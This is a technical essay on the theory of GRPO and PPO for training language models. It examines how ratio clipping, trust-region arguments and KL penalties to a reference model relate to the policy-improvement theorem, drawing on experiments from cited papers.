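When developers apply PPO to language models, they usually train a value model alongside the policy, often of comparable size, to estimate the advantages. GRPO removes it. For each prompt, the sampling policy writes a group of G responses y_1, …, y_G with scores R_1, …, R_G, and the algorithm maximises

E [ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t { min( r_{i,t} Â_i, clip(r_{i,t}, 1 − ε_clip, 1 + ε_clip) Â_i ) − β D_{i,t} } ],

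with

Â_i = (R_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores),

D_{i,t} = π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1.

Both probabilities in D_{i,t} are those of the sampled token, and |y_i| is the response's length.

Most of these terms come from earlier work. The ratio and the expectation over the old policy's responses come from the surrogate, as in TRPO, and the minimum and the clipping come from PPO. The group's average reward replaces the learned value function as the baseline for judging a response, and every token in the response gets the same advantage.

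GRPO divides the sum over a response's tokens by the response length |y_i|, whereas the theorem's surrogate only sums over the tokens. With equal advantages and a fixed group, a token in a 100-token response therefore gets ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response.

The last term resembles the theorem's penalty, but it estimates KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). It comes from the practice of training language models using PPO with a similar penalty in the reward. The term is outside the minimum, so clipping does not affect it. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) derives that a token whose ratio has passed the upper clipping limit adds nothing to the policy gradient, but the KL term still acts on it.

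A penalty on the divergence from the sampling policy would be closer to the theorem, and *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses one in its GRPO baseline, with a coefficient of 0.04. The models in these experiments were trained from scratch, so there was no reference model. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when the only reward came at the end, and its error rose during training.

### When clipping does nothing

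GRPO's developers first used it in 2024 on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 64 responses per question, each up to 1,024 tokens long, and made only one update per batch, with a KL coefficient of 0.04 and a learning rate of 1e-6. The model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent.

That last setting disables clipping. On a fresh batch every ratio is exactly 1, provided the software computes both sets of probabilities identically, and 1 lies inside any clipping range. The gradient of a ratio at that point equals the gradient of log π_θ, so the policy part of GRPO's gradient reduces to

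(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t Â_i ∇ log π_θ(y_{i,t} | s_{i,t}).

When GRPO takes only one gradient step per batch, it is REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with group-relative advantages. The probability ratios all equal 1 when the gradient is computed, and they change only after the update, when the algorithm has finished with the batch. Tightening ε_clip from 0.2 to 0.01 would therefore not change the run.

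The size of the step therefore depends on the learning rate, gradient clipping, and any KL term. Gradient clipping, which is unrelated to ratio clipping, caps the length of the gradient vector before the optimizer uses it. Neither gradient clipping nor the learning rate measures how much the policy's probabilities change. The KL term does, but relative to the reference model, and its gradient is zero at the first update of a run because the trained policy and the reference model are still identical.

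The only part of the theory that still holds is that the surrogate and J have the same gradient at the old policy, which does not tell us whether a learning rate of 1e-6 is small enough.

Experiments give conflicting evidence on whether the missing constraint does harm. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), GRPO with one update per batch improved at first and then collapsed, after drifting far from the reference model. In *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which trains agents on long interactive tasks, one update per batch worked better than splitting each batch into two successive updates. The split lowered the score by 17.4 points, although clipping never affected more than 0.3 percent of tokens. According to the paper, the split also changed the batch size and the number of updates, so the gap does not show that off-policy data itself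 is harmful. The two results suggest that the stability of one update per batch depends on settings unrelated to ε_clip.

### When clipping becomes active

Ratios move away from 1 once the algorithm takes a second gradient step on the same batch, which can happen within a single pass over the data. The training report for DeepSeek's reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes generating 8,192 responses at a time, splitting them into 16 minibatches and making one pass over them. The ratios are 1 for the first minibatch, apart from numerical differences, but the policy has changed fifteen times by the sixteenth.

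The same report gives a clipping range of 10 for the model's first reinforcement-learning stage. Read literally, this allows ratios from −9 to 11, but a ratio cannot be negative, so the lower limit never takes effect and clipping never zeroes the gradient for a response with a negative advantage. The objective as printed uses ratios for whole responses, which vary much more than ratios for single tokens, so 10 may be less lax than it looks. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one may make training unstable.

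Numerical differences can also move ratios away from 1. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) made one update per group of responses, but computed the old probabilities with the network in evaluation mode and the new ones in training mode. Of 434,000 training steps, 1,057 (about 0.24 percent) had at least one token with a ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2. This count overstates the effect of clipping, because clipping changes a token's gradient only if the ratio is above 1.2 and the advantage is positive, or the ratio is below 0.8 and the advantage is negative.

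Stale data can trigger clipping only if the denominator of the ratio is the probability under the policy that generated the response. Some systems instead recompute the denominator with the trainer's latest parameters. The ratio then starts at 1 however old the response is, so staleness does not trigger clipping.

Clipping can matter a great deal once the ratios move away from 1. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) removed it from off-policy GRPO updates, and the gradient norm grew about 200-fold. The ratio is used both to reweight old samples and to trigger clipping, and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested these uses separately. In its experiments, removing the reweighting but keeping the clipping made almost no difference to performance, whereas REINFORCE with neither collapsed. This result fits poorly with the usual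 justification, which relies on the reweighting to make the objective an estimate of the theorem's surrogate.

Frequent clipping does not necessarily change the policy that training converges to. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) reports experiments with exact updates, free of sampling noise, in which clipping was active on 54 to 100 percent of samples early in training. Every run still converged to the same policy as the unclipped update.

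### GRPO in 2026

Current versions of GRPO have moved further from the original objective. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev et al., 2026) describes the variant that JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, used to train its 12-billion-parameter coding model. This variant has no KL term, and according to the report, recent large open systems have converged on leaving it out. It also omits the division by the standard deviation and gives every token in the batch equal weight. The clipping range is asymmetric, from 0.8 to 1.28, which leaves more room to raise probabilities. The peak learning rate is again 1e-6, and the gradient norm is capped at 1.

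Mellum 2's training allows rollouts up to two steps old, but its clipped ratio compares the trainer's current policy with its policy just before the step. Each step uses 256 prompts with 16 responses each. This equals the stated batch size of 4,096, which suggests one update per step. If so, the clipped ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect here either. A separate rule discards tokens on which the training and generating software differ too much.

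*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics problems, similarly describes training with no KL term, an asymmetric clipping range and no division by the standard deviation. It dropped the KL term because the trained policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of its two graphics processors.

The table sets the theorem's requirements against the standard form of each algorithm.

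| Theorem | TRPO | PPO with clipping | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate summed over the old policy's states | Sampled surrogate | Sampled surrogate with clipped ratios | As PPO, averaged within each response in the original version |
| Exact advantage of every action | Estimates from sampled rewards | Estimates that use a learned value function | Response's score relative to its group, the same for every token |
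| Largest divergence from π_old in any state | Average KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) over sampled states | No divergence in the objective, only ratios of sampled tokens | As PPO; the original adds a penalty on KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) |
| Penalty with coefficient C | Limit δ, typically 0.01 | Zero gradient for some tokens outside the clipping range | As PPO, but idle when every ratio is 1; otherwise learning rate, gradient clipping and any KL term |
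| Penalised surrogate of at least zero after the update | Line search on the sampled surrogate and average KL | No check | No check |

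## Does ratio clipping keep the new policy close to the old one?

The improvement theorem needs the TV between the two policies, taken over the whole vocabulary. PPO and GRPO instead test the probability ratio of the one token that the sampling policy happened to write. The TV in a state s is half the average of |r − 1| over the tokens that the old policy might write:

TV(π_old(· | s), π_θ(· | s)) = ½ Σ_a π_old(a | s) · |r(a) − 1|,

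where r(a) is the ratio for token a. If every token in the vocabulary kept its ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, the TV would be at most 0.1. If that were true in every state, the theorem's condition on the largest distance would hold as well.

Clipping uses only the sampled token's ratio, which is one term of the sum. Qi and colleagues describe |r − 1| for that token as a noisy, single-sample estimate of the average. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the old policy samples the first. An update leaves that token at 0.5 but moves all of the third token's probability to the second. The sampled ratio is 1, so clipping does nothing, yet the TV is 0.2 and KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) is infinite. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) prove in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that, in general, keeping the sampled action's ratio in range does not bound this KL when there are three or more actions.

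Averaging many samples from the same state would reduce the noise, but two long responses rarely share a state beyond the first few tokens. A batch can still estimate the average TV over all the states it visits, as half the mean of |r − 1| across its tokens. Achiam's version of the bound uses this average as its distance. Fresh responses give the best estimate, because the update has fitted the tokens it trained on. Clipping treats each token separately and does not use the average TV.

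### Why a clipped token can keep moving

Clipping does not keep even the sampled ratios within the clipping range. Every ratio is 1 at the first gradient step on a batch, so that step follows the unclipped surrogate. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) points out that the size of this step depends on the steepness of the surrogate and on the optimizer, and that the step can move the policy arbitrarily far.

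A clipped token contributes no gradient, so nothing pulls its ratio back while the other tokens in the batch keep changing the same parameters. Suppose tokens A and B both have positive advantages, and increasing a parameter raises A's log-probability twice as fast as B's. A's ratio reaches the clipping limit of 1.2 first, so A stops contributing to the gradient. B's gradient keeps increasing the parameter until B's ratio is also 1.2, and A's ratio is then 1.2² = 1.44. If A were eight times as sensitive as B, its ratio would end at about 4.3.

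Momentum can also keep a ratio moving away from 1 for several steps after that ratio's own gradient has become zero, because common optimizers move the parameters along a running average of recent gradients.

Wang and colleagues give an exact condition under which a clipped token's ratio moves further out of range. For a token with a positive advantage, every sufficiently small step has this effect if the gradient of the whole batch's objective points in a direction that also raises the token's ratio. For a token with a negative advantage, the same is true if that direction lowers the ratio. In a sample of a million actions from simulated control tasks, the condition held 25 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the task.

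### What happened on simulated robots

The first measurements came from small networks controlling simulated robots. Wang and colleagues trained PPO with the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 and recorded the ratios at the end of each update. On three of the tasks, more than 30 percent of the ratios were outside this range. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost every task.

Clipping still restrained the policy considerably. When Wang and colleagues widened the clipping range to 0.4–1.6 or removed clipping, the largest ratios and KL divergences grew much larger and training failed on every task.

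Wang and colleagues' method, Truly PPO, tests KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) in the sampled state instead of the ratio. If the KL exceeds a threshold and the token's term in the objective has improved, the method subtracts a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back. Its average reward was 4,085 against PPO's 3,276 on a walking task and 3,264 against 2,849 on a hopping task, but slightly lower than PPO's on a swimming task. Wang and colleagues prove that expected reward cannot fall under an idealised version, which uses the largest KL over all states and the theorem's coefficient C, and maximises the objective exactly. The version they ran uses sampled states, a coefficient of 5 and ordinary gradient steps, so the proof does not cover it.

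Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO's largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit of 1.2 on a simulated humanoid. The mean KL between successive policies still stayed about as well controlled as in TRPO, which limits it explicitly. Measurements on fresh data gave similar results. These runs therefore came closer to satisfying the average-distance version of the theorem than the version with a maximum over states.

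Clipping is only part of what keeps the KL under control. Engstrom and colleagues compared standard PPO with a stripped-down version that had the same clipped objective but lacked implementation details such as reward scaling and a falling learning rate. The mean KL rose throughout training in the stripped-down version, but in standard PPO it peaked halfway and then declined.

They also trained PPO without clipping, using at least 80 agents for each estimate:

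| Task | PPO | PPO without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 2,867 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,371 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 831 |

The unclipped version was clearly worse only on Walker2d. Tuning probably explains the apparent conflict with the failures that Wang and colleagues saw. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings for each version, and the best policy learning rates for the unclipped one were 5 to 7.5 times lower. Small steps can apparently provide much of the benefit of clipping, at least for networks of this size.

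### Rare tokens and common tokens

A robot in these tasks has a handful of joints to control, whereas a language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens, most of them with tiny probabilities. The same ratio can then mean very different amounts of movement. Qi and colleagues compare two changes:

| | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 |
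| Common token | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

With a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, PPO stops reinforcing the rare token long before its ratio reaches 100. It doesn't clip the common token's change, although that change moves about 19 times as much probability. The theorem's penalty depends on the probability moved, so clipping is too strict for the rare token and too lenient for the common one.

The upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio has no effect on a token whose old probability is above 0.83, because a ratio of 1.2 would take its probability past 1. *BandPO* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) shows why a wider fixed range does not solve the problem. A token at 0.08 can rise by only 0.016 before PPO clips the ratio. Letting it rise by 0.4 would require an upper limit of about 6, and a token at 0.8 would then have no upper limit in practice.

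Qi and colleagues tested whether clipping rare tokens more strictly slows learning. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, using GRPO with a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.28, and switched clipping off for tokens whose probability under the old policy was below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.1, training reward rose substantially faster than under ordinary GRPO. Most of the tokens that ordinary GRPO clipped had probabilities below about 0.15.

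Removing only the upper limit for rare tokens kept the model's entropy high, meaning that its probabilities stayed spread over many tokens, but did little to speed up learning. Removing only the lower limit made learning much faster at first, but performance then declined as the entropy collapsed. Removing both limits worked best.

In a separate run, Qi and colleagues listed the tokens that GRPO clipped most often. They found many numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Next" and "Since", and argue that clipping interferes with tokens that matter for reasoning. The list is weak evidence for that, since it also contains "the" and the comma, and any common token in mathematical text is likely to appear on it. The relaxation experiment is more persuasive, but it does not support a trust region as such, because the model learned faster with both limits removed, when a token's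 probability could rise from 0.05 to 0.95 without restraint.

### Limits on probability instead of ratios

Qi and colleagues propose divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which keeps PPO's one-sided structure but changes the clipping test. DPPO sets a token's gradient to zero if the ratio has already moved in the direction that the advantage favours and the estimated divergence between the two policies in that state exceeds a threshold δ.

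Computing the exact divergence would require storing the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every position. DPPO's binary approximation therefore groups all tokens except the sampled one into a single category. For the TV, this leaves only

|π_θ(y_t | s_t) − π_old(y_t | s_t)|,

which needs the same two numbers as the ratio. The KL version applies the formula for KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) to the same two categories.

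BandPO derives the same limits in a different way. For each token, it computes the highest and lowest ratios possible under any policy whose divergence from the old one is at most δ. Li and colleagues prove that the extreme cases scale the probabilities of all the other tokens by a common factor, which reduces the problem over 100,000 probabilities to one equation in the ratio r. For TV, the equation is p · |r − 1| = δ, where p is the token's old probability, so the limits are 1 ± δ/p. These match DPPO's limits because p · |r − 1| is the absolute change in the token's probability. The KL limits also match if both methods use KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) and the same δ.

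With the thresholds from most of DPPO's large experiments, a token can move within these ranges before its gradient disappears:

| Old probability | Clipping, 0.8 to 1.2 | TV threshold 0.2 | KL threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 to 0.00012 | 0 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.05 |
| 0.08 | 0.064 to 0.096 | 0 to 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 |

The TV version is much looser than clipping for rare tokens and practically identical for very common ones. It would even allow the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 that Qi and colleagues use to illustrate the danger of clipping, which only the KL version stops.

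Qi and colleagues' main comparison used about 13,000 mathematics problems and five training set-ups, with Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. The GRPO baseline had a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.27. They tracked accuracy on two years of AIME, a competition exam, averaging over 32 answers per question. In all five set-ups, both versions of DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher final accuracy. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model using a learned reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended responses, rose from 59.4 percent to 77.1 percent with GRPO and 80.9 percent with DPPO.

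The TV version always allows at least as much downward movement as clipping at 0.8, so its success mostly supports the claim that clipping is too strict with rare tokens. These results give less support to the claim that clipping is too lenient with common tokens. DPPO's stability experiments bear more directly on that second claim, but in those experiments the generation and training software compute different probabilities for the same tokens.

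Unlike clipping, DPPO and BandPO never stop a token's update while the policy in that state is still inside the trust region. Grouping tokens together can lower a divergence but never raise it, so if the binary estimate exceeds δ, the true divergence does too. However, the true divergence can exceed δ when the binary estimate does not. In the three-token example, the sampled token's probability did not change, so the binary estimate is zero although the TV is 0.2.

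A finer approximation, which tracks the 20 most probable tokens separately, would detect that shift. In one run, those 20 tokens held 99.4 percent of the probability at the start and 99.9 percent after 100 steps, so the estimate should usually be close to the true divergence. In training, the finer approximation gave no significant improvement over the binary version. Even an exact divergence would not guarantee that the policy stays within δ, because the method still only removes gradients, and other tokens and momentum can push the policy past δ just as they push ratios past 1.2.

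TROLL, presented at ICLR 2026, addresses this last problem with a projection. During training, if the KL divergence between the network's distribution at some position and the old one exceeds a limit, TROLL replaces the network's distribution with the nearest one inside the limit. It then differentiates through the replacement, so a position outside the limit can still supply a gradient. To save memory, it works with only the most important tokens. This is closer to TRPO's constraint than ratio clipping is, because it limits the whole distribution at a position and not just the probability of the sampled token. However, the limit covers only positions in the batch, and the model generates text without the projection, so TROLL still doesn't meet the theorem's condition, which applies to every state.

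### Comparing the rules

Generalized proximal policy optimization (GPPO), the October 2026 framework of Cai and colleagues, classifies most of these methods by which divergence they use, such as TV or KL, and how they estimate it from a sampled token. PPO's ratio test corresponds to TV with a single-sample estimate, and DPPO's TV version corresponds to TV with a binary estimate. Cai and colleagues add an "atomic" estimate, which is the sampled token's own term in the divergence, so it equals the single-sample estimate times the token's old probability.

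They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with each combination, for 400 steps on mathematics and 600 on programming. Each step used 1,024 responses of up to 20,000 tokens and made eight updates. The scores are averages over four benchmarks in each subject:

| Rule | Divergence and estimate | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, range 0.8 to 1.2 | TV, single sample | 27.7 | 52.4 |
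| As in DAPO, range 0.8 to 1.25 | KL, single sample | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| DPPO | TV, binary | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| RIPO, limits 1 ± √(δ/p) | Chi-squared, atomic | 40.5 | 57.2 |
| Best new combination | KL, atomic | 41.5 | 59.7 |

The two rules with atomic estimates lead in both subjects, but Cai and colleagues give no error bars. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.25 accounts for half of the gain in mathematics. Either training is extremely sensitive to that limit or chance contributes a lot to the differences.

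The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of better measurement from the effect of looser limits. Cai and colleagues chose δ so that each single-sample rule had a lower limit of 0.8, then kept the same δ for the other estimates. Because the old probability is below 1, an atomic estimate is always smaller than the single-sample one, so the same δ always permits more movement. A fairer test would set each rule's threshold so that all the rules produce the same average TV per update.

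The winning rule's success is hard to attribute to a tighter trust region. For a token with probability 0.08, the rule's own upper limit is so loose that only a separate cap of 10 on the ratio applies. One update could therefore raise the token's probability to 0.8, giving a total variation distance of at least 0.72 in that state. Cai and colleagues' theorem guarantees improvement when the divergence is small enough, but it concerns the exact divergence in the worst state, while the algorithm tests an estimate from one token.

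### The case for clipping

Critics often contrast clipping with a KL penalty, as if only the penalty had a basis in the theory. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, prove that the two can have identical gradients. Their objective adds a term to the surrogate for each sampled token,

r_t Â_t + β_t log π_θ(y_t | s_t),

where β_t is a coefficient that the algorithm recalculates at every step and treats as a constant when it differentiates. The second term is what a sampled estimate of KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) contributes to the gradient. The first term's gradient is r_t Â_t ∇ log π_θ and the second's is β_t ∇ log π_θ. Setting β_t = −r_t Â_t for tokens that PPO would clip, and zero for all others, makes the two cancel exactly where clipping would remove the gradient.

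The identity is correct, but clipping does not pull the ratio back towards 1 as an ordinary penalty with a positive coefficient would. For a token with advantage +1 and ratio 1.5, β_t is −1.5, which exactly cancels the surrogate's gradient and leaves no gradient to reduce the ratio. Colletti and Holzinger leave open which choices of coefficient would preserve the improvement guarantee.

Colletti and Holzinger's experiments are a better practical argument for clipping. On five simulated-robot tasks with five seeds each, clipping and its KL form gave identical final rewards, as the proof requires. Penalties with one coefficient for the whole batch did about as well on the easier tasks but much worse on the two hardest. On Ant, a four-legged robot, clipping scored 2,193, a fixed penalty 16 and an adaptive penalty 159. Colletti and Holzinger attribute the gap to the single coefficient, because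 one large enough to restrain a few runaway samples also holds back all the well-behaved ones, which clipping leaves alone. They did not test this on language models.

A second defence of clipping is that it does not move the fixed points of training, where the expected update is zero. As a policy approaches a fixed point, successive policies become nearly identical and their ratios return to 1, so clipping no longer takes effect. Consistent with this, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* reports that clipped runs converged to the same policy as unclipped ones. In simulations with up to eight passes over each batch, clipped runs ended within 0.074 of the predicted fixed points in summed absolute difference, which is a TV of at most 0.037. For comparison, GRPO's fixed points lay 0.50 to 1.10 from those of the alternative algorithm in the study.

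This makes it less likely that clipping systematically steers training towards the wrong policy. But the simulations had small sets of possible answers, and language-model training usually stops long before it reaches a fixed point. The improvement theorem concerns each update, and a run can reach the right policy even after many updates that lowered the expected reward.

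## What does GRPO's KL penalty to a reference model guarantee?

TRPO limits the KL divergence from the policy of one update ago, while GRPO uses a penalty with coefficient β on the KL divergence from a reference model that stays frozen for hundreds or thousands of updates. So although the two terms look similar, the theorem behind TRPO's limit does not directly justify GRPO's penalty.

### Distance from the last step and distance from the start

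After the first update of a run, the reference model is no longer the policy that generated the data, so its distance from the trained policy does not bound the error in the surrogate objective.

Keeping policies close to the reference model indirectly limits how much a single update can change them. If the old and new policies are each within a TV distance of 0.1 from the reference model, they are within 0.2 of each other, so the success rate could still fall by as much as 0.2 in one update. This 0.2 bound doesn't tighten as updates get smaller, so it cannot show that small updates bring improvement.

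Resetting the reference model brings the policy's distance from the reference closer to its distance from the current policy at each update. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, describes an iterative version in which an outer loop copies the current policy into the reference model, trains for a fixed number of steps, and repeats. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a reset every 400 steps with β = 0.001, and one of its runs lasted 10,400 steps and used 26 successive reference models. Right after a reset, the penalty measures distance from the current policy, as the theorem requires, but by the end of the interval the reference is again hundreds of updates old.

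Resetting the reference model before every update would make the two divergences identical. But in a run that takes one gradient step per batch, the penalty would then have no effect, because the KL gradient would be zero at the start of every update, as it is at the start of a run.

### How far the reward can drift

The penalty does support a different guarantee. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1. The expected rewards of two policies on a prompt then differ by at most the TV between their response distributions, and Pinsker's inequality turns this into

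|J(π_θ) − J(π_ref)| ≤ √(½ KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)).

The KL here is between the two models' distributions over whole responses, averaged over prompts. If it is 0.02, the trained model's success rate is within 0.1 of the reference model's. Length affects this bound only through the KL, which by the chain rule adds up over tokens. At 0.001 per token, the bound is 0.71 for a response of 1,000 tokens. At 2,000 tokens it reaches 1, the largest difference possible, so it no longer constrains the success rate.

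The inequality limits gains as well as losses. Raising a success rate from 0.2 to 0.8 requires a KL of at least 2 × 0.6² = 0.72, and at that KL the inequality also allows a fall from 0.2 to zero. A run that greatly improves the success rate therefore requires a KL too large for the bound to offer much protection.

The drift bound is already vacuous at a KL of 2, and adding the penalty does not guarantee that the KL stays below that. If training ends at a policy whose penalised objective is no worse than the reference model's, then β times the KL is at most the gain in reward, which is at most 1. The KL is therefore at most 1/β, which is 25 for β = 0.04, the original GRPO setting, and 1,000 for DeepSeek's 0.001.

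The same inequality holds for any score between 0 and 1, including scores that training never used. For example, if the KL is 0.02, the probability of answering in the wrong language also changes by at most 0.1. This is the best formal argument that the penalty protects against forgetting. But the argument covers only prompts where the KL is small. A run on mathematics problems computes the penalty only on those problems, so the policy can stay close to the reference model there while changing a lot on medical questions.

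### What an exact maximiser would achieve

Let π* be the policy that maximises J(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref). The reference model is one of the candidates, and its own penalty is zero, so π* must do at least as well:

J(π*) − J(π_ref) ≥ β KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≥ 0.

If π* becomes the new reference model, the argument applies again, so expected reward never falls from one reset to the next. This result doesn't depend on the response length or the largest advantage. Those quantities appear in the improvement theorem because it replaces J with a surrogate computed from old data, whereas this argument uses J itself.

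That is also why the result gives little practical assurance. Training follows noisy gradients and does not maximise J minus the penalty exactly. The argument still works for any policy whose penalised objective is at least J(π_ref), but checking this condition requires measuring J on fresh responses, which already shows whether J rose. A neural network also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the inequality holds only on average over prompts, and performance on some prompts may get worse.

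If every conceivable policy is allowed, the maximiser has an explicit formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. With a 0-or-1 reward, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct response by e^(1/β). It leaves the relative probabilities of the correct responses unchanged, and likewise those of the wrong ones. A response that the reference model can never produce keeps probability zero. At β = 0.04 the odds rise by a factor of e^25, or about 72 billion, so a penalty of this size would barely restrain a perfect optimiser.

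Resetting the reference model to the current policy weakens the restraint further. Two rounds of exact maximisation with a reset in between multiply the odds by e^(1/β) twice, which is the same as one round with β halved. With 26 reference models and β = 0.001, the equivalent coefficient relative to the original model would be about 0.00004 if every round reached its optimum. Although no real run gets that far, resets still stop the penalty from limiting total drift from the initial model. In exchange, they make the repeated-improvement argument possible.

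### The success rate under repeated exact updates

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so it does not maximise the raw reward. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out how this affects the success rate when the reward is 0 or 1 and the reference model stays fixed.

Let p be the sampling policy's success rate on a prompt. A correct response has the advantage (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p) + s), and a wrong one has −p/√(p(1 − p) + s), where s is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The gap between them is 1/√(p(1 − p) + s). Putting these advantages into the exponential formula in place of the reward gives the next success rate:

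p_new/(1 − p_new) = p_ref/(1 − p_ref) · exp( 1 / (β √(p(1 − p) + s)) ).

The exponential is always greater than 1, so the success rate is above the reference model's after every round. The same holds at a fixed point, a success rate that another round would leave unchanged. Mroueh proves that the rates converge to a fixed point if they start close enough to it and β exceeds a threshold that depends on the fixed point.

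A guarantee that the policy's success rate stays above the reference model's is weaker than a guarantee that it improves at every update. With a reference success rate of 0.001, β = 5 and s = 0.00001, a case that Mroueh reports as divergent, the formula gives success rates of 0.35, 0.0015, 0.14 and 0.0018 after the first four rounds. While success is rare, a correct response has a very large standardised advantage, so the update raises the success rate sharply. At 0.35 the advantages are much smaller, and the penalty pulls the policy almost all the way back towards the reference. The second round therefore cuts the success rate by a factor of more than 200, even though each round maximises its objective exactly.

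A coefficient of 5 is far higher than normal. At β = 0.04, a single exact round would raise the success rate to nearly 1 on almost any prompt that the reference model sometimes solves.

The theorem assumes that there is no clipping, that the group's statistics equal their true values, and that each round finds the best of all possible policies under the exact KL. The reference model must also solve the prompt sometimes, but not always. Mroueh also covers the case where each round misses the best policy slightly. If the resulting TV errors add up to δ over all rounds, the success rate ends within 2δ of the fixed point, but nobody knows δ for a real training run.

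Mroueh tested the theory by training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on grade-school math problems from GSM8K, with β = 0.1 and ten gradient steps per batch. Over 1,319 test questions with 50 samples each, the average success rate rose from 21 to 37.5 percent. As the theory predicts, the success rate barely changed on questions that the reference model never solved.

The theory fits less well elsewhere. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of success by at least e^20, or 485 million, so it predicts near-certain success on any question that the reference model solved even once in 50 attempts. The measured success rates moved towards their fixed points and then stopped getting closer, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors. The theory seems better at predicting which questions will improve than at predicting the success rate a run will reach.

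### Estimating the penalty from sampled text

So far we have assumed the penalty is the exact KL, but training code usually estimates it from the sampled tokens, using one of three formulas that John Schulman described in a blog post. The formulas use the ratio w = π_ref/π_θ, which is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the trained model's.

| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Average gradient when used as a loss |
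|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log w | KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) | Zero |
| k2 | ½ (log w)² | Close to the KL if the policies are similar | Gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) |
| k3 | w − log w − 1 | KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) | Gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) |

GRPO estimates the KL divergence with k3, which adds w − 1 to the simpler estimator k1 = −log w. Here w is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the trained policy's. Both estimators are correct on average if the tokens are sampled from the trained policy, because w − 1 then averages zero. But k1 is noisy, and it is negative whenever the trained policy gives a token less probability than the reference model does. Adding w − 1 makes the estimate non-negative and generally reduces the noise.

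The last column of the table comes from Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. An unbiased estimate can have a biased gradient because the parameters affect the KL in two ways. They change the estimate for each response, and they change how often the policy writes that response. By the product rule, for any unbiased estimate k,

∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇ log π_θ(y)].

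When software differentiates a loss computed on text already sampled, it produces only the first term. For k1 this term is zero on average, so using k1 as a loss adds noise to training without restraining the policy. For example, suppose a policy succeeds with probability p. The derivative of k1 with respect to p is 1/p after a success and −1/(1 − p) after a failure. Weighted by p and 1 − p, these add up to 1 − 1 = 0.

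The gradient of k3 therefore comes entirely from the term w − 1. Tang and Munos show this by multiplying that term by an arbitrary constant λ. The estimate of the KL remains unbiased for every λ, but its average gradient is λ times that of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). The strength of the restraint thus depends on a term added only to reduce noise. Tang and Munos call the resulting regularisation incidental and treat it as a bug.

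### Where the reversed penalty leads

A single-action example shows how much the order matters. Treat a whole response as one action, with a reward of 0 or 1, a reference success rate of 0.01 and β = 0.04. Raising the success rate p by a small amount raises the expected reward by the same amount, so the reward has slope 1. Training settles where β times the slope of the penalty is also 1, which means that the penalty's slope must be 25. The two slopes are

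KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref): log[p/(1 − p)] − log[0.01/0.99]

KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ): 0.99/(1 − p) − 0.01/p

| Success rate p | Slope of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) | Slope of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.96 | 7.8 | 24.7 |
| 0.9999 | 13.8 | 9,900 |

The penalty that k3 actually enforces reaches a slope of 25 at a success rate of 0.96, whereas the intended penalty reaches it only when the policy fails about once in 730 million attempts. The k3 penalty is weaker than the intended one at middling success rates but far stronger near a success rate of 1. This is because KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) grows without limit as the trained policy stops producing responses that the reference model would write, 99 percent of which are wrong in this example.

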